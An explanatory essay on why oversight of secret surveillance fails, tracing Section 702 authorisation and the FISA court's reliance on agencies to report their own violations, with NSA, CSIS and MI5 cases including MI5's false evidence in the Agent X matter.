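# Why oversight of secret surveillance fails and how it could be made to work

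## How secret surveillance is authorised and checked

In secret surveillance, a state intercepts and searches communications without telling the people concerned. Most democracies let their intelligence agencies do this, chiefly to learn about foreign governments, terrorism and weapons. The people who choose the targets, gather the data and read it form the operational chain. Most democracies have also set up overseers, which are bodies outside this chain that authorise, review or investigate the surveillance.

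Overseers differ mainly in when they act. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), a US court that sits in secret, rules on surveillance before it starts, and the Independent Control Council in Germany does similar work for the country's foreign intelligence service. In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how agencies use their powers, while the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who believe an agency has spied on them unlawfully. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews agencies' past activities. Legislatures also have intelligence committees, and many agencies have an inspector general, an internal investigator with some independence from the agency's head.

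### One message, from target to deletion

Section 702 shows the stages of such surveillance clearly because the US government publishes a good deal about the programme's rules. Congress added it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers, such as email and telephone companies, without a warrant for each person. This is programmatic authorisation, meaning approval of a whole programme and its rules rather than of each target or search. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) sets the limits for up to a year at a time and the government then picks targets within them. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official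 statistics cited in anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) renewed the programme in April 2024 and added rules on searches by the FBI. It also let the government compel help from a much wider range of companies, which Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, criticised in testimony to the Senate.

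Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, suspects a freight broker in Istanbul of buying parts for a missile programme. The broker uses an American email provider to write to a machine-tool dealer in Ohio. The US Intelligence Community's guide *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026) describes what would happen to his message.

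The process starts before anyone has considered the broker as a target. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISC certifications that name the categories of intelligence the agencies want. In 2025 the court approved the categories of foreign governments, counterterrorism and weapons proliferation, along with a new one for the drug trade. Three sets of rules accompany the certifications. Targeting procedures govern whom the agencies may select, querying procedures govern how they search what they have gathered, and minimisation procedures limit how long they keep information about protected persons (in practice, Americans), who sees it and how they share it. The judges test the certifications and procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and take past violations into account. They must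 also appoint an amicus, a lawyer or expert who advises the court and represents no client. If the judges find shortcomings, they can order the government to fix them. The court can therefore refuse approval before any collection begins, but the papers it reviews do not name the broker.

An analyst then proposes the broker's email address as a target. The broker must be a foreigner outside the United States who is reasonably likely to possess, receive or communicate intelligence on one of the approved topics. The analyst may not target him in order to read the dealer's mail. Three trained NSA analysts review the proposal, and nobody outside the agencies has to approve it. The Department of Justice reviews a record of every targeting decision, but only afterwards.

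Collection begins when the government serves the email company with a directive, a legal demand for the target's communications. The company can challenge the directive before the FISC, which allows the court to intervene while the operation is running. But the company has little reason to do so, because the privacy at stake is someone else's and refusing to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a report from NPR.

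The agencies collect the message to Ohio with the rest of the broker's mail. The dealer is not a target, so they call this incidental collection, meaning that they captured his communications because he was in contact with a target. According to the Intelligence Community's guide, the agencies have been unable to devise an accurate and repeatable estimate of how much of the total involves Americans, so their overseers lack a basic measure of the intrusion they are supposed to limit.

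The message is now stored in a database that only analysts trained in the rules may open. The FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center each receive a small part of the collection, and the FBI's part must relate to an open national security investigation. Some months later an FBI agent searches the Bureau's system for the dealer's email address. A search of data already collected is called a query, and this one is a US person query because the address belongs to an American. It brings up an American's correspondence from a programme that may target only foreigners. Some queries need a lawyer's or a senior official's approval first, and the Justice Department audits every US person query by the FBI within 180 days. No judge approves the search. Reformers want a warrant to be required at this point, whereas *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the view that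 the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds.

If the message proves useful, an analyst writes a report on it. The analyst will usually leave the dealer out or refer to him as "named U.S. person #1", a practice the agencies call masking, unless readers need his identity to understand the intelligence. After a set period, the agencies must delete any remaining raw material, regardless of the nationality of the people in it. If someone discovers a violation before then, the remedy may include deleting the data immediately and recalling reports that relied on it.

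Most of the outside scrutiny comes late in this sequence. At least every two months, officials from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) review each agency that holds the raw data. Congress receives regular reports, and the agencies must promptly disclose any breach of the rules to the FISC and to Congress. These checks are real and extensive, but the Justice Department is a less detached reviewer than it may seem, since the FBI is part of it. Nearly all the later checks also depend on records that the agencies make themselves, such as the stated reason for a target or the log of a query. Even an audit of every entry in a log will miss queries that were never logged. Goitein told the Senate that the true number of FBI searches may be much higher than the known figure, because the FBI had failed to track them all.

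### Why the ordinary checks are weak

When the police search a house, the owner normally finds out. She can hire a lawyer, dispute the warrant or go to a newspaper, and challenges like these do much to keep police searches lawful. The dealer in Ohio can do none of this. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote in a June 2026 piece on Techdirt's *section 702* page that people whose communications have been surveilled will not know it and have very few ways of finding out. This also makes complaints bodies less effective, because the people with the best grounds to complain may never suspect anything. Criminal trials, where searches are usually tested, don't help much either. Prosecutors need the Attorney General's approval to rely on FISA material, and they may use an American's incidentally collected messages against him only in cases involving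 national security or a handful of other very serious crimes.

Journalists can't easily provide the missing scrutiny. FISC orders are classified when the court issues them, and the government often publishes a redacted version only several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Until then, reporters have almost no information about an order unless someone leaks it.

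The courts hear only one side. When the government asks the FISC for an order against an individual, the judge considers the application *ex parte*, with no opponent present. Judges ordinarily rely on each party to point out what the other has left out. When only the government appears, the law relies on its honesty and imposes a duty of candour, the obligation to tell the court or overseer all relevant facts, including unfavourable ones. Some legal systems also bring in a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded person's interests in closed proceedings. Special advocates restore some of the opposing argument, but, like an amicus, they have to work from what the government discloses.

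The underlying problem is information asymmetry, because the overseer knows mainly what the agency shows it. Lawmakers try to narrow the gap through self-reporting, which requires an agency to find its own violations and tell the overseer about them, but this too relies on the agency's willingness and ability to look. An overseer may also spend years in closed rooms with an agency's staff and hardly ever meet anyone the agency has watched. This can gradually lead to capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the agency's interests or share its outlook.

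### The case for secrecy

The secrecy that causes these problems has a serious justification. Interception works only while the target keeps using the channel. If the broker learned that the NSA was reading his account, he would move to another one, and if the NSA had to publish its method, everyone else in his trade would move too. The lost intelligence could be hard to replace. According to the Intelligence Community's guide, Section 702 is often the primary or only source of intelligence in places where other kinds of access would be extremely dangerous or costly. Michigan Public reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme. The programme is clearly not marginal, although that figure comes from an interested party and measures use rather than value.

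Secrecy also protects some of the people under surveillance. Agencies sometimes suspect innocent people, and a public list of suspects would ruin reputations that a secret inquiry leaves intact.

These considerations led to the compromise Congress made in FISA in 1978. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes the statute as establishing judicial and congressional oversight while preserving the secrecy that monitoring threats requires. A few people with security clearances review the surveillance on behalf of a public that can't. This arrangement is reasonable only if those people can see what they need to see.

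The argument for secrecy is strongest for the names of targets and for technical methods, and much weaker for the number of times an agency broke the rules or for a court's reading of a statute. Official policy partly accepts this. When ODNI released redacted FISC opinions, it explained that it had withheld passages whose release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and that its review had also ensured that no redaction served to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. The test is sensible, but ODNI consulted the Justice Department, the NSA, the CIA and the FBI on what to withhold. Their own conduct is often the subject of the opinions, and outside readers cannot check the redacted text.

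### Section 702 since June 2026

Section 702, which has always had an expiry date, expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had passed several short extensions during the spring, and a three-year renewal with moderate reforms looked possible. Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official known for attacking the president's perceived foes, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who usually side with the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, Michigan Public reported.

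Collection continued regardless, because the 2008 act's transition rules keep any order, authorisation or directive in force until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and congressional aides say that the FISC gave a one-year approval in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service adds that the court keeps its supervisory role in the meantime, and that providers must still comply and are still protected from liability. After the Protect America Act of 2007, a forerunner of Section 702, expired, the FISC similarly held that directives already issued under it remained binding. According to a senators' letter reproduced by Senator Wyden's office in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, the current order dates from 17 March 2026, so collection can run until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before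 New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the same end date.

Without new legislation, the government would then generally have to apply to the FISC for a separate order on each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court probably could not handle close to the current number of targets that way, and many of them might not meet the standard. Two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to cover the gap. Surveillance under such an order would rest on presidential authority instead of the statute that provides for annual review by the FISC.

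Supporters of the programme would rather renew it before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, sits in January 2027. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before January because he expects waiting to produce "a very different 702". Sledge reports that Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's best-known critic in Congress, opposes renewal in this session without major reforms. Guariglia (2026, *EFF to Congress*) objects to using any must-pass bill to decide the matter. On 18 November negotiators from the two chambers had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and anoni.net had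 no later decision to report on 4 December.

The order that keeps the programme running was still secret at that date. In April, Cotton and Senator Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked for its release within 15 days so that senators could debate renewal with the court's findings public. EPIC, a privacy group that has sued ODNI to obtain the opinion, calls the order the only legal document allowing the programme to continue and says the opinion describes "major compliance problems". Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the government is breaking the law by withholding it.

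## Reliance on agencies to report their own violations, and why discovery takes years

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) explains that Rule 13(b) of the FISC's rules of procedure requires the government to disclose only the violations it discovers. An agency can therefore comply with the rule without telling the court about a violation that nobody at the agency noticed, or that someone noticed but thought was lawful.

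### From a violation to a report

Suppose an NSA analyst runs a search that the court has forbidden. The agency's software first has to log the search. Someone then has to notice the entry among thousands of lawful ones and recognise that it broke a rule. That person must pass the matter to the agency's lawyers, and the lawyers must report it, through the Justice Department, to the court. The number of reports is therefore the number of violations multiplied by the probability of passing each step:

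reports = violations × P(logged) × P(noticed) × P(recognised) × P(reported)

Each probability applies only to violations that have passed the earlier steps. The last one covers both the referral to the lawyers and their report to the court.

In a hypothetical year with 1,000 violations, an agency's software might log 80 per cent of them, or 800. If compliance staff notice half of those (400) and recognise 70 per cent of the 400 as violations (280), and 90 per cent of the 280 are reported to the court, it receives 252 reports. The court then learns of only about a quarter of the violations, even though none of these rates is evidence of a rogue agency.

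The court sees the 252 reports but cannot infer from them how many violations occurred. The figure would be the same if the agency had committed 252 violations and reported them all, or committed 5,000 and missed or withheld most of them. Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. If violations fell to 700 the next year while better audits raised the share noticed from 0.5 to 0.8, the court would receive 282 reports, and the agency would look slightly worse despite having improved in both respects.

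A standing fault, such as a badly configured filter, is a little different because it is a single problem that someone either finds or doesn't. If it has a 25.2 per cent chance of reaching the court each year, and the years are independent, the average wait is 1/0.252, or about four years. The years probably aren't independent, though. Engineers who misunderstood a system last year are likely to misunderstand it this year too, which would make the wait longer.

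All four steps have failed in practice. Some NSA systems for searching collected messages were not connected to the agency's query audit system, so internal reviews for forbidden searches did not cover those systems, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017). At the FBI, a filter tool ran searches that the Bureau did not track.

Even a logged search may escape notice if the person running it doesn't know anything is wrong. Over five days in April 2008, 31 NSA analysts searched a restricted database of phone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had cleared for such searches. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that the analysts did not know they were searching that database. The government reported the episode to the court in October 2008.

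Staff can also notice an event and decide that it doesn't count as a violation. *Court*, a Washington Post article by Leonnig (2013), described an NSA review of a January 2008 incident in which a switch apparently confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20. The agency collected data on numerous calls from Washington. The reviewers found "no defects to report" because the data was only metadata (records of who called whom, and when), and it seems nobody told the court.

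Delays at the reporting step are easier to measure. When the NSA learns that a target is in the United States or is an American, it has five business days to tell the Justice Department and ODNI. The agency began moving to a new reporting system in August 2024. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), it sent 63 late notifications from June through August 2024. In the next three months it sent 889, with an average delay of about 11 business days.

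### What the court can find out for itself

In August 2013 the Washington Post reported that NSA staff in Washington were overstepping their authority thousands of times a year, citing internal records leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Walton, by then the FISC's chief judge, told the paper in a written statement that the court is "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided" to it and has no capacity to investigate noncompliance. He added that every other court is in the same position when enforcing the government's compliance with an order.

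The comparison with other courts is only partly right, because most courts have an opposing party who will complain if the government disobeys. Leonnig found that the FISC had five staff lawyers to read the government's own reports of violations.

EFF (2013) went a little far in taking the statement as an admission that the court could not do the oversight that President Obama and others had said it did. The judges can demand more detail about any incident, and some have asked to inspect operations at NSA headquarters. Walton himself had once locked NSA analysts out of a database. But judges can use these powers only once they know there is something to ask about.

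Even the leaked records could not show how well the reporting chain worked. Leonnig told PBS NewsHour's *Surveillance court can't stop NSA from violating privacy* that they were an internal audit covering only the NSA's headquarters, and that they did not reveal how many of the incidents had reached the court. They also counted only the violations the NSA had noticed, so the number it missed remained unknown to the court, the newspaper and probably the agency.

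### Five violations and their dates

The first of five well-documented cases began in May 2006, when the FISC allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The court let analysts search the records only with numbers for which they had a reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to terrorism. But the NSA automatically compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff. By January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the court's standard, according to Walton's 2009 order.

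Two of the cases involved upstream collection, in which the NSA intercepts internet traffic as it crosses the main cables and switches. In 2011 the government disclosed that the agency was acquiring whole "transactions", which could bundle a target's message with other people's messages, including purely domestic ones. Judge John Bates ruled in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011 that the rules for handling some of these bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA then accepted a ban on searching upstream data with Americans' names, addresses or other identifiers, but Judge Rosemary Collyer recorded in her 2017 opinion that its analysts had kept making such searches.

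The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) obtained warrants to intercept communications and kept the metadata ("associated data"), including that of people who posed no threat. paNOW's *CSIS broke law by keeping sensitive metadata, Federal Court rules* (2016) reported Justice Simon Noël's finding that the service had done this illegally for ten years.

In the British case, MI5, the domestic security service, held intercepted material in a computer system without adequate controls on copying and deletion. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled this unlawful and dated the serious failings from late 2014.

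| Violation | Began | Overseer learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone-records alert list | May 2006 | 15 January 2009 | July 2013 in outline, September 2013 in detail |
| NSA upstream collection of domestic messages | Before the first Section 702 approval in 2008 | 2 May 2011 | 21 August 2013 |
| Forbidden NSA searches of upstream data | After the ban of November 2011; reviews confirmed cases from early 2015 | 24 October 2016 (full scope) | May 2017 |
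| CSIS retention of associated data | 2006 | During the hearings that led to the judgment of 4 October 2016 | 3 November 2016 |
| MI5's unlawful data storage | Late 2014 | February 2019 | May 2019 |

It is uncertain when the forbidden searches began. The court knew of some breaches before October 2016, but the government had greatly understated how often they happened. The NSA's inspector general first examined January to March 2015, and early results from other reviews suggested the problem was widespread in every period they covered. The problem could therefore have lasted anywhere from just under two years to nearly five before the court learned its extent.

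The Canadian start date of 2006 comes from the judgment, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2016), a partisan outlet. Noël wrote that the court learned only at the hearings that the programme had existed since that year. The Federal Court of Canada's *Judgment and Reasons* (2016) is dated 4 October, and the public version appeared a month later.

### Systems that nobody fully understood

The alert list is the best-documented example of an agency not knowing what its own systems were doing. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted the first report to the court on the phone-records programme, which wrongly stated that every foreign number on the list had met the suspicion test. The lawyer circulated the draft and asked recipients to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the error. Later reports repeated similar descriptions until December 2008.

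The NSA said its technical staff and lawyers had unknowingly used the same terms to mean different things. It also conceded that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. This explanation is plausible, and it shows how the violation could go unnoticed. Spotting it required knowing both what the software did, which the engineers knew, and what the court had been told and had ordered, which the lawyers knew.

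In January 2009 the NSA's director ordered an "end-to-end" review, which traced the phone records through every system that handled them. By 18 February the agency had found a second tool that had been making unapproved searches since May 2006. It completed a similar review of a separate internet metadata programme that August, and afterwards discovered that it had been collecting unauthorised data since 2004. Bates noted that virtually every record in that programme contained some. The NSA found these years-old faults within months of starting to look, so much of the delay seems to have come from not looking sooner.

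New software did not reliably solve the problem either. Walton cited a filter, in a matter before another FISC judge, that was supposed to stop the NSA from collecting too much. The filter had not worked since the agency switched on the collection site in July 2008, and the agency did not discover this until January 2009. By 17 March 2017, the NSA had spent more than four months identifying the systems that stored or searched upstream data and was still not quite finished.

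The FBI made a similar mistake in November 2020, when an error in a software update stopped the automatic deletion of some emails and chats. As a result, the Bureau wrongly kept about 72 million items. According to the 2025 opinion, FBI staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date, and the Bureau sent out information from them in 193 reports or other disclosures.

### Disagreement over what counts as a violation

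The FBI's trouble with Section 702 searches came partly from a dispute over what the rule meant. The rule requires that a search be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. From about 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which audits the searches, saw a growing number that they thought failed this test. Some FBI staff were running large batches of names to check whether the files held anything derogatory, with no specific reason to expect that they did. The auditors considered each name searched this way a violation, but staff who read the standard more loosely didn't think they had anything to report.

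The disagreement lasted for years. In 2018 the FISC said the lack of a common understanding between the FBI and the division had contributed to the improper searches. In September 2021 the court still called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient", according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Even after work to align the two interpretations, the FBI kept pressing to use Section 702 searches to vet potential informants it did not suspect of anything, according to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022).

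The two sides also disagreed about when the government had to correct the record. The duty to notify the court covers "material" facts. The FBI took this to mean only facts that would have decided the outcome, but the inspector general thought it should include any fact capable of influencing it. Under a narrow definition like the FBI's, the government can withhold an error from the judge on the ground that the ruling would have been the same anyway. EPIC's summary attributes delays in reporting to this dispute.

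In the alert-list case, some NSA staff believed that the court's restrictions applied only to "archived" data, so searching records as they came in required no approval. Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and could have avoided the rule by searching first.

A more recent dispute shows how an agency can discover a possible violation and then argue that none occurred. The NSA was automatically searching Section 702 data with identifiers that it had targeted under Executive Order 12333, which governs surveillance under presidential authority. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. In December 2024 the government told the court that internal policies kept the NSA's practice within the FISA definition, so the difference in definitions had caused no violations. The judge did not think the information supplied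 fully supported this claim and ordered the government to provide more.

### What samples miss

Auditors usually cannot read everything, so they check a sample, which can easily miss rare violations. In 2011 the NSA manually reviewed a representative sample of its upstream collection. Among 5,081 bundles of messages, it found 10 (about 0.2 per cent) that contained a purely domestic message and another 224 that it could not classify with certainty, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. An auditor who checked only 500 such bundles would have had about a 37 per cent chance of finding none of the clear cases, since (1 − 10/5,081)^500 is about 0.37.

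Even a rate that low can produce many violations. The NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 9 per cent of them upstream. Gaist (2013), in *Declassified secret rulings found NSA spying program unconstitutional*, put the annual total of purely domestic communications at 58,000 or more. The NSA did its count only after the court began asking questions.

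A larger sample does not help if the violations lie outside the set the auditor samples from. The inspector general's first study of the forbidden NSA searches covered only one quarter of 2015, some of the agency's systems, and the identifiers of Americans who were already targets under other parts of FISA. It still found improper searches, but it could not show how many such searches analysts had made with other Americans' names or on other systems.

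The Justice Department audits every search that the FBI labels a US person query, not just a sample, but these audits don't cover searches without that label. According to the 2025 opinion, one quarterly report to the court counted 2,275 labelled searches and another 56 that agency staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. Reviewers had to find those 56 by other means.

### Knowing and not telling

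Concealment is the most serious cause of delay and the hardest to establish, because outsiders cannot tell whether an agency hid a violation or didn't know about it. After learning of the alert list, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) asked the government which officials had known before 15 January 2009 that the list contained unreviewed numbers. This was the right question, but the court had to ask the people whose conduct was in doubt. In its *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the Department of Justice did concede that the NSA's descriptions had been inaccurate.

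Part of the delay in reporting the forbidden upstream searches clearly came from the government's failure to inform the court. When the FISC held a hearing on 4 October 2016, the NSA's internal reviews were already under way, but the government did not tell the court until 24 October, two days before the deadline for a ruling. Collyer attributed the silence to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. Those 20 days were a small part of the total delay, though, and confusion about the agency's systems probably caused much more of it.

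In Canada, by contrast, hardly any of the ten-year delay can be put down to failed detection, because CSIS knew it was running a data-retention programme. It had not told the judges who approved its warrants what became of the data. The official summary in the Federal Court of Canada's *X (Re)* (2017) describes this as a breach of the duty of candour, since a court cannot properly assess a warrant without knowing how long the agency will keep what it gathers. An agency can breach that duty without lying, by wrongly thinking a fact irrelevant, although the World Socialist Web Site equated the breach with lying. On the day the ruling became public, the service's director expressed regret for the failure and announced that CSIS had halted all access to the data (Coulombe, 2016, *CSIS Director statement regarding decision of the Federal Court*).

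MI5 knew of its storage problem before it told IPCO, and better logs or larger samples would not have shortened that delay. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that MI5's senior management should have dealt with the failings much sooner. MI5 later gave courts false evidence in the case of an informant called Agent X.

### From the overseer to the public

Even after an overseer learns of a violation, secrecy can keep it from the public for years. The public first read about the 2009 phone-records violations in summaries that ODNI released on 31 July 2013, more than four years after Walton's order. The summaries omitted how long the problem had lasted. The Bates ruling stayed secret for 22 months, until August 2013 (Savage, 2017, *NSA Declassifies Internet Surveillance Files from 2011 Case*). During those months, in 2012, Congress renewed Section 702 without a public debate about the constitutional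 violation the court had already found.

Publication has sometimes been much quicker since then. The web address for Collyer's opinion in *Appendix of Amicus Laura Donohue* (Donohue, 2018) indicates that it was released on 11 May 2017, 15 days after the court filed it. In Canada the public waited about a month after the judgment, and the government immediately announced that it would not appeal (Goodale, 2016, *Statement by Public Safety Minister Ralph Goodale*). So a court can publish a ruling on a secret programme promptly if the government cooperates.

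The recent American record is worse. The public waited six months for the FISC's March 2025 opinion and still hasn't seen the one from March 2026. *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington 2026) describes a lawsuit by the Cato Institute, Eddington's employer, for FBI records of violations between June 2023 and August 2024. The FBI estimated that there might be 39,650 pages, some perhaps duplicates, and planned to release 128 in the first month. At that pace, releasing the rest would take almost 26 years.

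### The case for self-reporting

Defenders of self-reporting can cite the same cases. The government told the FISC about the alert list, the upstream bundles and the forbidden searches. No outsider could have reported them, because none had access. Gaist reports that a senior official told USA Today the Director of National Intelligence released the Bates ruling in 2013 because he believed it showed "effective self-policing". Peter Swire, a privacy scholar, reached a similar conclusion in testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird. One of its headings describes the result as timely and reliable reporting.

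Collyer gave the system qualified support even in her 2017 opinion. She concluded that the agencies generally found and fixed problems in good time, largely because of checks by the agencies themselves, the Justice Department and ODNI. In a footnote she added that they too often failed to tell the court promptly. She pointed out that preliminary notices are meant to inform the court while the investigation is still going on. One arrived eleven months late, which the government blamed partly on the NSA's efforts to work out a remedy. Another was five months late because of an office reorganisation.

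I would not put much weight on the list of successes, however, because it consists of violations that somebody eventually reported or exposed.

The known cases show that a serious violation can reach the court through the reporting chain, but they can't show what share of all violations do, because they exclude violations that nobody found. The confusion over area code 202 became public through a leak, and the Canadian programme ran for a decade before the judges heard of it.

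How well the chain works depends largely on incentives. An agency that reports a violation is certain to face awkward hearings and lost access. If it keeps quiet, it faces worse consequences, but only if someone else finds out. Suppose exposure would hurt the agency five times as much as reporting. A purely self-interested agency would then report only if it put the chance of exposure above 20 per cent. Harsher penalties do little when that chance is close to zero, so self-reporting works best alongside some independent means of discovery.

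The overseer can also change the consequences of delay. In March 2009 Walton let the NSA go on collecting phone records but barred it from searching them for intelligence without case-by-case approval, except to meet an imminent threat to life. A senior intelligence official told Leonnig that the affair led the agency to increase its compliance staff dramatically. In 2011 and 2016, by contrast, the government asked for more time to explain its upstream violations, and the law kept the existing authorisations in force while the court waited. Collyer eventually granted a shorter extension than the government wanted. Before it ran out, the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice that had caused much of the trouble.

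Individual staff also need a reason to admit violations. FBI rules from 2023 impose escalating consequences for repeated negligence and refer reckless or deliberate misuse to the Bureau's Inspection Division. Distinguishing negligence from more serious misuse makes it safer to admit an honest mistake. Judges and committees should also be careful when interpreting the number of reports. If they treat every rise as proof of worse conduct, they will punish the agency that searches hardest for its own violations.

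Finally, finding violations requires people who are paid to look for them. The NSA's inspector general and compliance office uncovered the scale of the forbidden upstream searches, and the Justice Department's lawyers identified many of the FBI's. All of them worked for the government but were somewhat removed from the people running the searches. The FBI created its own Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 to do similar work. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the office had helped but had consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the office's staff learned that the FBI planned to merge it into another division and eliminate the position of its head.

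## Misleading statements to courts and legislatures

An agency may give a false answer when an overseer asks about a suspected violation. In the best-documented example, the United Kingdom's MI5 gave false evidence about an informant the courts called Agent X. The case did not concern interception, but MI5 also misled IPCO and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which oversee its interception too and had no better way of checking what it told them about that.

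### One officer's account

In June 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, was investigating X, a violent right-wing extremist. MI5's head of communications, known in the court papers as Officer 2, telephoned De Simone and said that X was an MI5 informant, hoping to keep X out of a forthcoming broadcast. MI5's standard policy is to "neither confirm nor deny" that anyone is an informant. This policy makes sense because once an agency denies one case, people will take its silence about the next as confirmation.

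By late 2021 the BBC was planning a programme alleging that X had abused two partners and had used his MI5 role to terrorise one of them, "Beth". Early in 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court for an injunction. MI5's evidence came from a deputy director, Witness A, who stated that in the 2020 conversations MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role. This was a corporate witness statement, in which one person gives an organisation's collective evidence. Witness A had not spoken to De Simone and was passing on Officer 2's recollection. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025) later pointed out in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* that the statement did not reveal this.

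The special advocates, who represented the BBC's interests in the closed part of the case, were suspicious and sent the government eleven questions, including whether notes existed, who had spoken to De Simone and how Witness A could be so sure. The answers came eight days later, after the hearing on whether to use closed proceedings and less than a week before the main hearing. MI5 said that nobody had made notes and that no policy required them. In fact, under its media policy, staff had to write up all contacts with journalists, and Officer 2 later told investigators that he had "almost certainly" made notes, which he no longer had.

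The government also argued that MI5 would have recorded any departure from the policy, so the lack of a record showed that Officer 2 had not departed from it. But a missing record is good evidence that something didn't happen only if someone would probably have recorded it. MI5 had just conceded that it had no notes of the conversations at all, so a record was about as likely to be missing whether or not Officer 2 had kept the secret. The judges thought the lack of a record should have made MI5 less confident.

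The government also argued that the BBC had not contradicted Witness A, but De Simone had said that the account did not match his recollection "in various respects". He said no more because he knew nothing of the closed exchange, and the special advocates could not freely discuss it with him. In April 2022 the court granted an injunction that stopped the BBC from identifying X but let it report the rest of the story.

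### How the account survived

IPCO nearly discovered the truth. In August 2022 its inspectors found a record authorising Officer 2 to tell De Simone about X if he thought it necessary. In February 2023 IPCO sent MI5 a draft report concluding that MI5 had departed from its policy, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*. The Commissioner still held that view in December. MI5 denied it, and IPCO accepted the denial in its final report in March 2024. Three months later the Tribunal, which was hearing Beth's claim against MI5, praised the "extensive lengths" to which the agency had gone to uphold the policy.

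By then the courts and IPCO had heard the same account several times, but every version came from Officer 2. If one officer's recollection has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, four officers who remembered the calls independently would all be wrong once in 10,000 cases, while four documents repeating one officer's account would all be wrong once in ten. An overseer who doesn't know where each document came from can easily mistake repeated versions of one account for independent evidence.

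The account was discredited only because De Simone had kept notes and a recording. In November 2024 he told MI5 that the BBC planned to report the truth. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by all of Witness A's account, and invited him to produce evidence. MI5's legal team listened to the recording at the BBC on 13 December, and five days later the government told the judge that part of its evidence might be wrong.

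### Two reviews that cleared MI5

MI5 apologised in January 2025. Its internal disciplinary investigation and an external review by Sir Jonathan Jones, a senior lawyer, both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Jones reasoned that Officer 2 had no motive to lie, because MI5 had authorised the disclosure, and that lying would have been foolish because De Simone might have his own record.

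Neither review had asked De Simone what Officer 2 said to him. He then produced evidence of nine calls, some lasting at least 40 minutes, in which Officer 2 repeatedly discussed X. MI5 had also departed from its policy on five other people De Simone was investigating. The investigators looked at the new material and did not change their conclusions.

On 2 July 2025 Carr and the other judges held that they could not rely on either review. They criticised the failure to contact De Simone, and also Jones's terms of reference, which told him to establish what had happened but not to make findings about why individuals had acted as they did. Jones had nevertheless found no deliberate deception, at first without having spoken to Officer 2. The judges also thought that investigators who had already declared their witnesses honest would find it hard to reconsider.

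MI5's handling of the reviews misled the court a second time. Jones produced a secret report and an open one. According to the BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy*, MI5's third-in-command assured the court that the open version gave a frank and accurate account despite what was left out. The government opposed giving the secret version to the special advocates until the judge made clear he would probably order it. The open version turned out to omit IPCO's investigation and the Commissioner's earlier conclusion that MI5 had departed from its policy.

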